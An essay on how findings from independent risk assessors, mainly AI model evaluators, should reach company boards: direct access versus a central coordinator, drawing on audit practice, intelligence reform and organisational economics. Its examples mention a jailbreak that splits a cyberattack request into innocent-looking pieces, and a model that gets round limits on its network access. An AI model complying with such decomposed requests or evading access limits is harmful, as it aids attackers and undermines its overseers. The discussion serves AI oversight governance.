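# Direct access of independent risk assessors to senior decision makers: independence versus coordination

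## What direct access means and what a coordinator does

Organisations often have some people assess risks and others decide what to do about them, so they must settle how the assessors' findings reach the decision makers. Suppose an outside evaluator finds a serious fault in an AI model a week before its release. The model refuses to help with a cyberattack, as it should, unless the user splits the request into innocent-looking pieces. The evaluator can take this finding directly to the company's board, or give it to the head of safety, who is preparing a combined report on the model for the board.

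If the evaluator goes to the board herself, the directors hear about the fault in her words and have a week to act on it, but they may lack context that the head of safety has. The head of safety may know that a monitoring system catches split requests, or that another evaluator has found a worse form of the same weakness, and either fact should change what the board does. A combined report would include that context, but it would describe the fault fully only if the head of safety passed it on intact. The head of safety may have a reason to play it down, because the company wants to release the model next week.

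The evaluator in this example is a risk assessor, meaning a person or body that judges how likely and how serious a harm is but does not decide what to do about it. The board is the decision maker because it has the authority to act on her assessment. Elsewhere the decision maker might be a chief executive, a minister or a head of government. The head of safety is a coordinator, who gathers several assessments, compares them and reports on them together. Direct access means a right to put findings to the decision maker without anyone in between approving or editing them. Reporting through a coordinator can lead to filtering, in which a finding is lost, delayed or softened as it passes through intermediate levels. Direct access can lead to stovepiping, a term from intelligence work for delivering raw or one-sided reports to the top without review by others who hold relevant evidence.

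A good coordinator compares and ranks assessors' findings as well as compiling them. Developers of the most advanced models typically assess them in two stages, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Internal teams assess what a model can do and whether the company's mitigations adequately control the danger. An outside evaluator may see only one of these stages. If she has tested only capabilities, she cannot tell the board whether the model is still dangerous with the mitigations in place. The coordinator can compare the two sets of results, check that both teams tested the same version of the model, ask why their results differ and rank the faults, so that directors with an hour for the subject spend it on the worst one. Each of these steps requires a judgement that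 the evaluator might reject.

### Who AI evaluators are

An AI evaluator is a risk assessor who tests AI models or examines a developer's safety practices. Some work on teams inside the developers. Others work for non-profits, such as METR, which studies the dangers of autonomous AI systems, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Commercial firms have also entered the field. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Governments have their own institutes, such as the Australian AI Safety Institute. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, looking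 for dangerous capabilities or for bad behaviour such as lying. They then write a report, which some publish in full. Developers often mention the results in a "system card", the document they release with a new model, but it can give few details of the method.

The week in the opening example is realistic, since outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model and got four. AEF-1, the voluntary disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, gives 20 business days or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs. Work done at that speed can be wrong. Even careful work may not generalise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results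 reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Short notice is therefore a reason for either route, because a hurried finding has more need of a second opinion but there is less time to get one.

### Degrees of access

"She reports to the board" can describe quite different arrangements. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly these:

1. Others pass on a written report. The assessor writes it, and somebody above her decides what goes up and in what form. The board may get the full text, or it may get one amber square on a dashboard.
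2. The report reaches the decision maker unedited. Managers can attach comments, but they cannot cut or reword anything. Directors can still fail to read it.
3. The assessor has a right to attend the meeting where the board discusses her subject. She can correct a misreading on the spot, although the chair still sets the agenda and the managers whose work she criticises are sitting across the table.
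4. The assessor has a right to meet the decision maker without management present. Directors can then ask questions that they would not ask in front of the chief executive.
5. The assessor has a right to call a meeting. Until this point somebody else has chosen the moment, and with a release date approaching the moment may matter more than anything else.

The first element of direct access, as defined above, is the unedited report. The later elements make it harder for others to weaken a finding by burying it, scheduling it late or explaining it away after the assessor has left.

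Direct access can include the right to have a meeting called. DCU's *Audit and Risk Committee (ARC)* (2026), the terms of reference for a committee at Dublin City University, requires the committee's secretary to call a meeting when the internal or external auditors ask for one that they consider necessary. Otherwise the committee has to meet only four times a year. Members get five working days' notice unless they agree otherwise. Under the same rule, an evaluator who asked for a meeting a week before a release would spend nearly all of that week waiting.

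"The board" can mean a committee rather than all the directors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets standards for the people who check an organisation's controls from within. Its *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) uses "board" for whichever body gives the auditors their mandate. Where they report to an audit committee, their discussions would not typically extend to the full board. An AI developer's equivalent is a board safety committee, a group of directors that oversees the company's safety decisions. OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report on the change. Access to a committee with that power is access to a decision maker, whereas a committee that can only advise is another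 intermediary, even if its members are senior.

### Evidence, audience and the power to block

Access to the decision maker is different from access to evidence, meaning what the assessor may inspect and whom she may question. An assessor can have either without the other. An embedded evaluator is an outside AI evaluator who works inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff (OpenAI prefers "embedded assessor"). In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for such work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their staff can see source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), depending on the task. Yet the "primary audience" for one of the four, the AI research company Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers, who may be the right people to fix a fault during training but do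 not decide whether to release the model.

Conversely, an evaluator might have a standing appointment with the chair of the board but nothing to tell her except the results of tests that any customer could have run. Critics of the OpenAI agreements have focused on access to evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), for instance, contrasts the pilot with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The complaint is fair, but resolving it would not by itself give any evaluator a route to the board.

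Another of the four, the non-profit Transluce, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it plans to provide its findings "to the company and to the public". "The company" could mean a research team or the board. An evaluator who may publish can reach directors indirectly, since they read the news, but this is slow if the developer can first ask for time to fix the fault.

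None of these rights includes the power to block a decision. Even if the directors listen carefully to an evaluator's reasons for delaying a release, they can still release the model. If she had a veto, she would be a decision maker too, and would have to weigh the disadvantages of delay against the harm. The division of labour was meant to spare her that judgement.

### Kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean at least four things, which do not always go together. Independence of judgement is a state of mind in which the assessor follows the evidence regardless of who dislikes the answer. Auditors call this objectivity and distinguish it from the conditions that make it easier. IIA's *Standards Update Mapping new to old* shows the earlier wording of the profession's standards beside the current text. The earlier wording defines objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude" and independence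 as freedom from conditions that threaten the auditors' ability to do their work without bias. The other three kinds of independence are among the conditions that make objectivity easier.

Funding can make assessors dependent on the companies they assess. METR does not take payment from AI companies or their employees, but NPR reports that it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other firms. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. This would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company's goodwill, though the industry would still be paying.

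Appointment covers who chooses the assessor and who can remove her. Under the new agreements, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats as a serious defect. A company has security reasons to vet people who will read its source code, but it could also use this power to keep out a difficult person, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

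The last kind is the reporting line. In the IIA guide's Three Lines Model, the first line is the managers who provide the organisation's products and services and handle the risks that come with them. The second is the specialists who monitor those managers and challenge them on risk, such as the head of safety in the opening example. The third is the internal auditors, who are independent of management's responsibilities and accountable to the board. Internal auditors are paid by the organisation they audit, so their independence depends heavily on the reporting line. The earlier standards gave the chief auditor "direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board", and suggested achieving this by having her report to both.

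A non-profit evaluator is in nearly the opposite position to an internal auditor, because it may take no money from the developer but still need the developer's permission to do the work. Personal ties can also affect its independence, and they are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. METR has disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Direct access fixes only the reporting line. An assessor who worries about her next contract can soften a finding before anyone else reads it, and the board will then hear the softened version even if she meets them privately.

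### Coordination and centralisation

Coordination is the exchange and comparison of work between bodies that may each keep their own authority. People who object to a coordinator often have in mind centralisation, the transfer of authority from several bodies to one. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2013), a legal study of how American government divides its powers, treats the two as separate dimensions. Centralisation can bring economies of scale and uniform treatment, while coordination mainly reduces duplicated effort and keeps agencies from working at cross-purposes. Agencies can cooperate closely without being merged, and merging them does not guarantee that their staff will talk to each other. Their later paper, *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11* (2020), applies the distinction to the reform of American intelligence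 after the September 2001 attacks.

Coordination also varies in degree. In the lightest form that Camacho and Glicksman describe, an agency merely tells others what it has already done. In stronger forms, agencies meet to discuss common problems, or one must invite comments from another, or must consider the comments and respond to them. In the strongest forms, agencies act only by vote or consensus, or one holds a veto over another. All coordination takes time. The strongest forms also encourage holdouts, and close coordination can lead to groupthink, in which members of a group value agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives.

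Government AI institutes are an example of light coordination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 under a name that referred to AI safety institutes. It has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). In July 2026 it issued joint guidance on automated tests of language models. Australia contributed through its own institute, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Members also publish their own papers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points readers to a Canadian paper on what evaluators should disclose and a French one on what to prioritize when time and computing power are short. The members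 compare methods and agree on some of them, but no central institute has replaced the national ones.

The same distinction applies inside a company. A head of safety who collects the evaluator's finding, compares it with the others and writes a combined report is coordinating, and the evaluator may still be free to speak to the board. But the head of safety alone has the authority to warn the board if company rules let no one else address it on safety. A combined report does not require such a rule, though some people favour one because a board that hears from everyone may hold no one responsible for the overall judgement.

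There are three positions on how assessors' findings should reach a senior decision maker. Supporters of direct access want assessors to report to the decision maker themselves, because each intermediary could filter the findings. Supporters of a central coordinator want one office to compare the assessments and take responsibility for the result, because a decision maker who hears from assessors one at a time may act on only some of the findings. Others want a joint assessment with a dissent channel, which is a protected way for assessors who disagree with the assessment to tell the decision maker.

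## The case for a direct line to the decision maker

Supporters of direct access argue that directors can recover missing context more easily than a missing finding. If the evaluator tells the directors about the split requests but does not know about the monitoring system, they can ask the head of safety whether anything would catch such an attack. If the head of safety leaves out the split requests, the directors don't know to ask about them, because a report that omits a fault looks the same as a report on a model without one. An unnecessary warning also does less harm, since it takes up half an hour of a meeting, while a lost one may lead the company to release a dangerous model.

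Supporters of direct access object to a combined report only if the board can get nothing else. Their argument depends on directors realising that they lack context, and they may not, because a vivid account of one fault can seem complete.

### How a finding gets lost

A finding can get lost on its way to the board even if no one means to hide it. Suppose the evaluator writes that the model completed the cyberattack in 40 of 200 attempts when she split the request into five or more pieces. Her contact on the testing team tells the head of safety that split requests sometimes get past the model's refusals. The head of safety tells the chief executive that some cyber risk remains, and the chief executive tells the board that outside testing found a few residual risks, which the safety team is managing. Each statement fairly summarizes the one before it, but the directors can't tell from the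 last one that the attack worked one time in five.

The economist Anthony Downs described this kind of honest compression in the 1960s. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) restates his point that when many officials each condense a message before passing it on, the result differs greatly in quality from the original. An economist writing on Econlib calls the effect "information leakage". Experts have little time and must choose what to leave out, and they lose precision when they replace jargon with plain words. The writer once described a Massachusetts blizzard to students in Louisiana as a "hurricane with snow". The phrase told them how serious the storm was, but somebody who heard it third-hand might take it literally. Questions to the expert would clear this up, but a decision maker several levels away cannot easily ask them. The writer accepts that a large organisation still learns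 more than one person could, despite these losses, so some layers are worth having.

Other losses come from people whose plans the finding threatens. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time and concluded that they inevitably distort the information they pass upwards. He also concluded that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. The people at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The paper summarises a theory that Downs later set out in full in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Its claims are a reason to expect filtering, but he listed them as hypotheses and didn't measure how much filtering occurs.

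Downs also sorted officials by motive. "Climbers" want promotion and "conservers" want to keep what they have, so either might soften bad news. "Advocates" judge proposals fairly within their own organisation but take its side against outsiders. A head of safety of this type could rank his own team's findings fairly but resist an outside evaluator's. Assessors have motives too. Downs's "zealots" are loyal to a narrow policy or idea, and an evaluator who has spent years on one danger might exaggerate it, a bias that direct access does not correct.

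In *Why organizations fail*, a survey of organisational economics, Garicano and Rayo (2015) explain why a board often cannot simply correct for a manager's bias. In one of their models, a boss must decide whether to continue a project, and a better-informed subordinate recommends that she continue or stop. He has had good, bad or terrible news, but she cannot check which, and he is keener than she is to continue.

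In a hypothetical example, a successful release is worth 10 to the board, a failed one 0 and a cancelled one 4. There is a 60% chance of good news, after which a release succeeds nine times in ten, a 30% chance of bad news, after which it succeeds one time in five, and a 10% chance of terrible news, after which it always fails. After bad news a release is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the board, so the board would rather cancel. The manager in charge also values success at 10, but cancellation is worth only 1 to him, so he recommends release after bad news as well as good. The board knows this, but his recommendation still implies a two-in-three chance of success, which is worth about 6.7, so the board follows it.

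In this example, the manager passes on news of a fault that would certainly make the product fail, because the manager does not want that either, but holds back less serious bad news. If the model is roughly right, the findings most likely to be filtered out are those that call for a delay or a costly fix.

The result depends on the board being unable to verify what the manager tells it. Garicano and Rayo note that if the evidence were verifiable, the manager would end up sharing all of it, however biased he was, because the board would treat silence as a bad sign. So the argument for direct access is stronger for an evaluator's judgement, such as how likely real attackers are to discover the trick, than for a transcript that shows the trick working. But the board can treat the manager's silence as a bad sign only if it knows that a test took place.

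Garicano and Rayo illustrate the problem with the case of Bruno Iksil, the JPMorgan trader known as the "London whale". Iksil and his direct boss obscured his losses for months by recording trades at the most favourable prices of the day, so top management did not know how large the losses were. Garicano and Rayo treat such cases as parables, because anyone who picks famous failures and looks back can find a cause that fits.

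### Three levels and a second route

Suppose an unwelcome warning has to go through three managers to reach the board, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the board is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, so the board misses about half of such warnings even though each manager passes on most of those they receive. Removing one level raises the chance to 0.64. To reach 0.9 with all three levels in place, each manager would have to pass on about 97% of warnings.

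The 0.8 is invented, and the multiplication assumes that each manager decides independently. Managers in one company often share a motive, such as meeting a release date. At the extreme, all three would pass on the same 80% of warnings, and a warning would arrive with probability 0.8. Cutting the chain from three managers to one would then not help, but a route around all of them would. The true probability could also be below 0.51, if each manager softens the warning a little and makes it easier for the next to drop.

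A direct line can be useful even if it is unreliable. Suppose the ordinary route fails 49% of the time and the evaluator's own report gets the directors' attention only 60% of the time. If the two fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.49 × 0.4), or about 0.80. Downs thought that duplicate channels and ways of bypassing intermediate levels only looked inefficient, because people at the top need them to find out how much distortion there is in the official channel. However, the calculation covers only warnings that deserve to reach the board, and managers help the board when they stop mistaken ones.

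Separate reports can also preserve information that would be lost if the assessors conferred first. Elliott, Golub and Kirilenko (2014), in *How sharing information can garble expert's advice*, model experts who each recommend an action and who may fear different mistakes. Sharing what they know helps the experts avoid errors, but it can make their advice less useful to the recipient. Suppose two assessors have each run one test. If they report before conferring, the board learns whether neither, one or both tests raised an alarm. If they confer first and both strongly want to avoid a false alarm, they may recommend release unless both tests raised one, and the board then cannot tell one alarm from none. This supports having assessors report before they confer, but not keeping them apart permanently.

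### Effects on managers and decision makers

People in the middle may edit less when they know that someone can bypass them. If the head of safety submits the combined report on Wednesday and the evaluator can speak to the directors on Thursday, he takes a risk by softening her finding, because the directors can compare the two accounts. Suppose this risk raises each manager's probability of passing on a warning from 0.8 to 0.9. The warning then arrives by the ordinary route with probability 0.73, even if the evaluator never uses her right to speak to the directors, as long as the managers believe that she would. How often assessors go to the board is therefore a poor measure of whether the right is working.

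A decision maker who heard a warning directly also cannot claim later that nobody told her. Garicano and Rayo have a second model for this, in which the subordinate and the boss want the same thing but information still does not reach the boss. Outsiders such as shareholders or courts can punish a boss who goes ahead after a warning but not one who never asked, so she may choose not to ask.

In the earlier example, whether the boss asks depends on how much cancellation is worth to her. If she doesn't ask, she releases the model and expects 0.6 × 10 = 6, since releases succeed 60% of the time overall. If she asks, the threat of punishment makes her cancel unless the news is good. When cancellation is worth 4 to her, asking gives her 7 on average, so she asks. But if her bonus depends on the release and cancellation is worth only 1, asking gives her 5.8, so she is better off not asking. Garicano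 and Rayo conclude that the more a boss stands to gain from success relative to cancelling, the less she wants to hear, unless the chance of certain failure is large.

In 2002, the White House Counsel reportedly told President George W. Bush, about the interrogation of terrorism suspects, that "for your own protection you don't need to know the details". Subordinates can also protect a boss this way without being told to. *Why Organizations Fail*, Barron and Powell's review of the survey, describes how subordinates may withhold useful information because sharing it would leave a paper trail and deprive a superior of deniability.

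Direct access solves this problem only if the assessor can report on her own initiative, as the Pentagon's test director can by statute. If she has to wait for an invitation, a boss who would rather not know can decline to invite her. Garicano and Rayo suggest a similar remedy, in which monitors report outside the line of business, for instance a chief risk officer who answers to the board and not to the chief executive. They also suggest the opposite remedy, secrecy, such as executive privilege, which shields the American executive branch's internal communications from outside scrutiny. If nobody can use a conversation against the boss, the boss has no reason to avoid it. Supporters of direct access therefore have to choose how much of the meeting to record. A full record makes it hard to deny that the warning was given, but it may also make both sides more guarded.

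Even with a direct line to the decision maker, assessors can't report a finding that nobody looked for. Garicano and Rayo cite an inquiry into safety at BP's refineries after the 2005 explosion at Texas City. Many workers believed that some incidents went unreported, partly because people feared blame. The inquiry also concluded that in the case of an earlier BP accident, cost pressures had kept staff from asking the right questions, and that eventually they stopped asking questions.

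The sociologist Harold Wilensky agreed with much of this diagnosis but thought that some distortion would remain however far an organisation changed its formal structure. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence 3* (2010), a blog post, quotes the closing chapter of his *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), where he argues that the causes of distortion are also things an organisation needs. Complex work calls for specialists, managers need a hierarchy to motivate and control staff, coordination requires some centralisation, and competition requires secrecy. He also partly blamed the listeners, writing that good intelligence is "difficult to come by and enormously difficult to listen to". A direct line helps far more with obtaining good intelligence than with getting decision makers to listen to it. The blogger is less pessimistic about people who bypass official channels on their own initiative,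 and takes an organisation's tolerance of them as a good sign, but warns against relying on heroes. A formal right of access would at least let ordinary employees do the same without having to be heroic.

### Why a firm might insist on the chain of command

The main theoretical objection is that a direct line can make managers behave worse. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, argue that a firm may gain by stopping employees from going over their bosses' heads, because a weak manager who fears exposure will avoid having talented subordinates. The more familiar explanation is that senior people have no time to listen to everyone.

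The model in a 2001 version of their paper has an owner, a manager and a worker. The owner hires the manager without knowing whether he is any good. The manager finds out once he starts, then recruits and trains the worker. The two carry out a project, and the owner sees whether it succeeds. A good worker with a bad manager can also try to get his job by sending the owner evidence about him that she cannot forge. The chance that her message gets through depends on the firm's rules, and ranges from zero under a strict chain of command to one if communication is completely open. If the message gets through, the owner fires the manager and promotes the worker. Otherwise the owner keeps the manager after a success and replaces him after a failure.

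A good worker therefore both helps and threatens a bad manager. Suppose the manager's projects succeed 40% of the time with a good worker and 20% of the time with a bad one. Under a strict chain of command, a good worker raises his chance of keeping his job from 20% to 40%. If the worker's messages reach the owner three-quarters of the time, a manager with a good worker keeps his job only when the project succeeds and the message fails to get through, a chance of 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. He now prefers a bad worker. If communication is completely open and nobody checks his hiring, he makes sure to get a bad worker, who has nothing credible to report. The owner ends up with a weaker team and hears no more than she would have under a strict chain of command.

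Friebel and Raith conclude that the best policy on letting workers bypass their managers can be closed, fully open or somewhere between, depending on the circumstances. They prove that a closed policy is better than a fully open one when the owner has no control over the manager's hiring, the future counts for no more than the present, and openness has no benefit besides exposing bad managers. Severance pay can reduce a manager's fear of a good worker, but it is worth the cost only if he would not lose too much pay with his job. Their evidence is mostly remarks in the management literature that bypassed managers feel resentful. They also cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% let subordinates appraise their managers. That result fits their theory, but it fits equally well with managers disliking criticism from subordinates.

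Much of the objection does not apply to an outside assessor. She is not a candidate for the head of safety's job, so she would not gain it by exposing him. Friebel and Raith expect firms to restrict communication more where subordinates could replace their superiors. If the board chose her, he also cannot protect himself by recruiting someone less capable. Her message is about a fault in a model, and his competence is at most a side issue. In Friebel and Raith's terms, that is a benefit of openness unrelated to catching bad managers. The larger such benefits are, the more open the firm should be, and the benefit of a warning about a dangerous release could be very large.

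The head of safety may still have a motive to resist her, because he can lose his job over the fault even if she never wants the job herself. Friebel and Raith similarly note that in firms that never promote people into their immediate superior's post, a worker who shows that her manager is bad can still get him fired. The head of safety can protect himself if he selects the evaluator, renews her contract or decides which systems she may inspect, because he can then choose a less capable one or show her less. OpenAI could use its power to vet many of its embedded evaluators for this purpose. For outside assessors, then, the objection is much weaker if the board, or someone outside the company, chooses the evaluator and decides what she may see.

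Evaluators on a developer's own staff are much more like the worker in the model. The head of safety may have hired them, controls much of their careers and knows that one of them might replace him. If the board gives them a direct line but leaves recruitment entirely to him, the team may be less able to find faults after a few years.

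## The case for a central coordinator

Supporters of a central coordinator argue that directors who hear from assessors directly often can't ask for missing context, because nobody in the room knows it exists. Suppose one evaluator finds that a model can discover new flaws in server software. She rates the danger as moderate because the model had no internet connection during her test. Another evaluator finds that the model sometimes gets round limits on its network access. He also rates the danger as moderate, because the model did nothing harmful once it was online. Together, the findings mean that the model might be able to break into other organisations' computers. If neither evaluator knows about the other's work, neither can warn the board, and directors who hear the findings a month apart may not connect them.

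A coordinator who reads two reports can notice when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose the directors think there is a 10% chance that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and an evaluator is four times as likely to report this danger if it is real as if it is not. One report should raise their estimate to 31%, and a second, independent report should raise it to 64%. But if both evaluators relied on the same answers to the same questions, the estimate should stay at 31%. Before the Iraq war, claims from one informant, known as Curveball, looked like corroboration because they appeared in several American agencies' assessments, according to Delegation Risk Framework's *Intelligence Community Failures*. A coordinator can catch this only if he asks where the evidence came from instead of just counting conclusions.

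Assessors also mean different things by the same words. One evaluator may call a risk "high" because the model answered most of her expert questions correctly, while another uses the word only when a novice completed a dangerous task with the model's help. A director who hears both will probably treat the two risks as equal. A coordinator can put both ratings on one scale, although an evaluator whose "high" becomes a "medium" may see this as filtering.

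### Competition for the board's time

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) points out that an individual can typically extract only part of the information relevant to a decision. Suppose twelve assessors have five findings each, and the directors need six minutes to understand a finding. In an hour, the directors can hear only ten of the sixty findings, whatever the reporting rules are. A coordinator could at least read all sixty and choose which ten they hear. This argument gets stronger as the number of assessors grows. With three assessors and two findings each, the directors could hear all six findings and would not need anyone to choose.

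If nobody ranks the findings, the evaluators have to compete for the directors' time. An evaluator who learns that only "critical" findings get onto the agenda has a reason to call hers critical. Once the others do the same, the directors can't use the label to set priorities, and they may listen to whoever they like best instead. A careful evaluator would then be at a disadvantage both for reporting a moderate finding and for having an awkward manner.

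Assessors who compete for a decision maker's attention also have a reason to withhold information from each other. Sales (2009), in *Share and Share Alike*, argues that intelligence agencies don't share information because they see sharing as a threat to their autonomy and to their influence over senior policymakers. If that is right, giving every assessor direct access could make it harder to combine what each of them knows, because an evaluator who shares a promising lead may see someone else take it to the board.

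Competition can also lead to duplication. The forum comment *From Priest & Arkin's Top Secret America* quotes a passage from the book in which Custer, the head of the US army's intelligence school, complains about agencies producing the same reports. He asked whose job it was to make sure that everybody didn't "gravitate to the lowest-hanging fruit", and according to the book it was nobody's. AI evaluators could easily duplicate each other's work too, since some dangers are much cheaper to test for than others, and no evaluator acting alone is responsible for the gaps.

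### The 9/11 Commission's proposal

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, made the classic case for a coordinator in *How to Do It?*, a chapter of its 2004 report. The Commission thought that complaints about poor "information sharing" described symptoms of a deeper problem, which was that nobody was firmly in charge of a case, with the power to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and track progress. Agencies did sometimes cooperate, with one defining the problem and asking the others for help, but the Commission distinguished this from joint action, in which people from different backgrounds define the problem together from the start.

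The Commission traced this partly to how the agencies had specialised. One intercepted communications, another analysed satellite images and another ran human sources. Specialisation had worked against the Soviet Union, when each agency could count tanks and missiles in its own way and pass on a finished report, but it worked badly against terrorists, because "no one component holds all the relevant information".

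The Director of Central Intelligence already coordinated the 15 agencies, but he also ran the CIA and served as the president's chief analyst. The Commission found that no recent director had done all three jobs well, and that coordination usually suffered. The director also lacked the powers he needed. He did not control most of the money, could not hire or fire most of the senior managers, and could not set common standards for staff and information systems.

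The Commission therefore proposed a National Intelligence Director who would have these powers and oversee centres that each combined all the intelligence on one subject. One of them, the National Counterterrorism Center, would also plan operations. Congress created the centre and the post later in 2004, naming the post Director of National Intelligence.

The Commission did not want the new director to run the CIA as well, because the CIA would be one of the agencies competing for money, and the director should not be "both one of the advocates and the judge of them all". A head of safety at an AI developer has the same conflict of interest if he runs his own testing team and also decides how much weight to give outside evaluators.

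The Commission also described how, after the attacks, officials circulated practically every reported threat, "however dubious", without anyone sorting them first. Some of these reports reached the president. The White House's national security staff had grown by half, but the Commission had the impression that day-to-day work, including sifting each day's threats, still consumed it. Officials were trying hard not to repeat the mistakes made before the attacks, so they did not want to hold back a warning. After an accident, risk assessors with direct access to a board might feel the same.

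Some of the Commission's case has little to do with how assessors report. It wanted someone to assign tasks to the CIA and the FBI and to move money between satellites and spies, but a coordinator of risk assessments needs neither power to write a good combined report. On reporting, the Commission favoured less centralisation than its reputation suggests. It hoped the president would look directly to the heads of the subject centres and balance their advice against contrasting views from department heads. It wanted agencies to keep their own databases but let other agencies search them, so that an analyst could find a clue without going through a central office. It also warned that the counterterrorism centre might concentrate too much power in one place.

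*Decentral Intelligence Agency* (2004), a blog post from the month after the report came out, objects that an intelligence "czar" would face the same overwhelming amount of information as everyone else. It concedes that a central store of information might help, but argues that this does not require central authority. The objection about volume is only partly right when applied to a board, because directors meet for a few hours a quarter, while a coordinator can work on the subject full time and employ staff. But the coordinator will also have to skim at some point, and may miss the connections he was appointed to find.

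The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* notes that people who want agencies to work more closely together often also want them to avoid groupthink. This objection is more serious because it applies even to a coordinator with unlimited time.

### When assessors follow each other

Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, used organisational economics to analyse the questions that two American commissions had raised. The 9/11 Commission examined the failure to prevent the attacks, and the other examined the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. The choice between independence and coordination is hard because a remedy for one failure may worsen the other. Bringing agencies together helps when each holds a different fragment of the information, but it may only make them more confident when several have accepted the same mistake.

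This can happen through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of several assessors runs their own test, which is right two times in three. They announce their verdicts in turn without showing their results. The first two say "safe". The third assessor's result is "dangerous", but she can infer that the first two results were both "safe", so she goes with the majority of the three results and says "safe" too. The fourth assessor learns nothing from her verdict, because she would have said "safe" whatever her result. He is therefore in the same position and also says "safe" whatever his result, as does everyone after him, so the board hears many matching verdicts based on only two tests.

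If assessors report in turn, and each goes by their own test when the evidence is evenly balanced, the group eventually settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many assessors there are. If they all report at once and the board follows the majority, the board is wrong about 14% of the time with nine assessors and about 4% with 25. The extra assessors help only if their verdicts are independent.

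Angela Hung and Charles Plott studied cascades in the laboratory by having people guess in turn what an urn contained. According to an article in Reason, they found two ways to improve the group's performance. One was to have everyone announce a guess at the same time. The other was to reward people when the majority was right rather than when their own guesses were right, which gave them a reason to disagree with earlier guesses if their own evidence pointed the other way.

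Cascades can easily occur without a coordinator, although they are often treated as an argument against coordination. If evaluators publish their reports or address the board one after another, the later ones know what the earlier ones said and may follow them. A coordinator can prevent this by collecting every assessment before circulating any of them, but can also cause a cascade by circulating a draft conclusion for comment. The order of these steps therefore matters a great deal, and getting it right takes almost no extra effort.

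Garicano and Posner returned to the subject in a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article, summarised in a Portuguese blog post, *Espiões dos EUA podem aprender com a Toyota* (2010). They called the reorganisation after 2001 a failure. In recent cases, including an attempted attack on an aircraft, they wrote that the 16 US agencies had held information but had not acted on it, because of poor communication, duplicated work and slow analysis. They were complaining of too little coordination more than five years after Congress had created a coordinator. Posner, who was also a federal judge, had guessed that the reform would "amount to rather little", according to OODA Loop's *Via AEI*. He thought that its supporters misunderstood the limits of intelligence, and compared them to a baseball commissioner who is scandalised that the best hitters fail 70% of the time and reorganises the leagues to fix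 it.

### Two divisions and a headquarters

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that local managers can do better than a central headquarters even when coordinating their decisions is very important.

For example, a carmaker might have an American and a Japanese division, each of which must choose the size of its next car. Each manager knows what customers in his own country want. A division loses money if its car does not suit its customers, and also if the two cars differ, because they can then share fewer parts. In the paper's notation, the American division's loss is (d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the sizes chosen for the American and Japanese cars, θ₁ is the size American customers want, and δ is the importance of matching the two cars. Each manager cares about both divisions but favours his own, while headquarters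 cares about both equally.

The company can let headquarters choose both sizes after hearing from the managers, or let the managers talk to each other and then each choose one. Nobody can check what a manager says about his customers, so he can exaggerate. If American customers want a somewhat larger car, the American manager says they want a much larger one, because he expects headquarters to compromise with Japan. Headquarters knows he exaggerates and can infer only roughly what the customers want.

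As shared parts become more valuable, headquarters pays less attention to local tastes and the managers exaggerate more. When the managers talk to each other instead, they exaggerate less, because a mismatch now hurts both of them and each becomes more willing to adjust to what the other says. If managers value their own division's profits three times as much as the other's, and matching the cars matters as much as suiting the customers (δ = 1), the paper's formulas imply that headquarters is left with about 7% of its original uncertainty about each market, and the managers with about 12% of theirs about each other's. When matching matters ten times as much, the figures are 9.6% and 10.3%, so headquarters has lost nearly all of its advantage.

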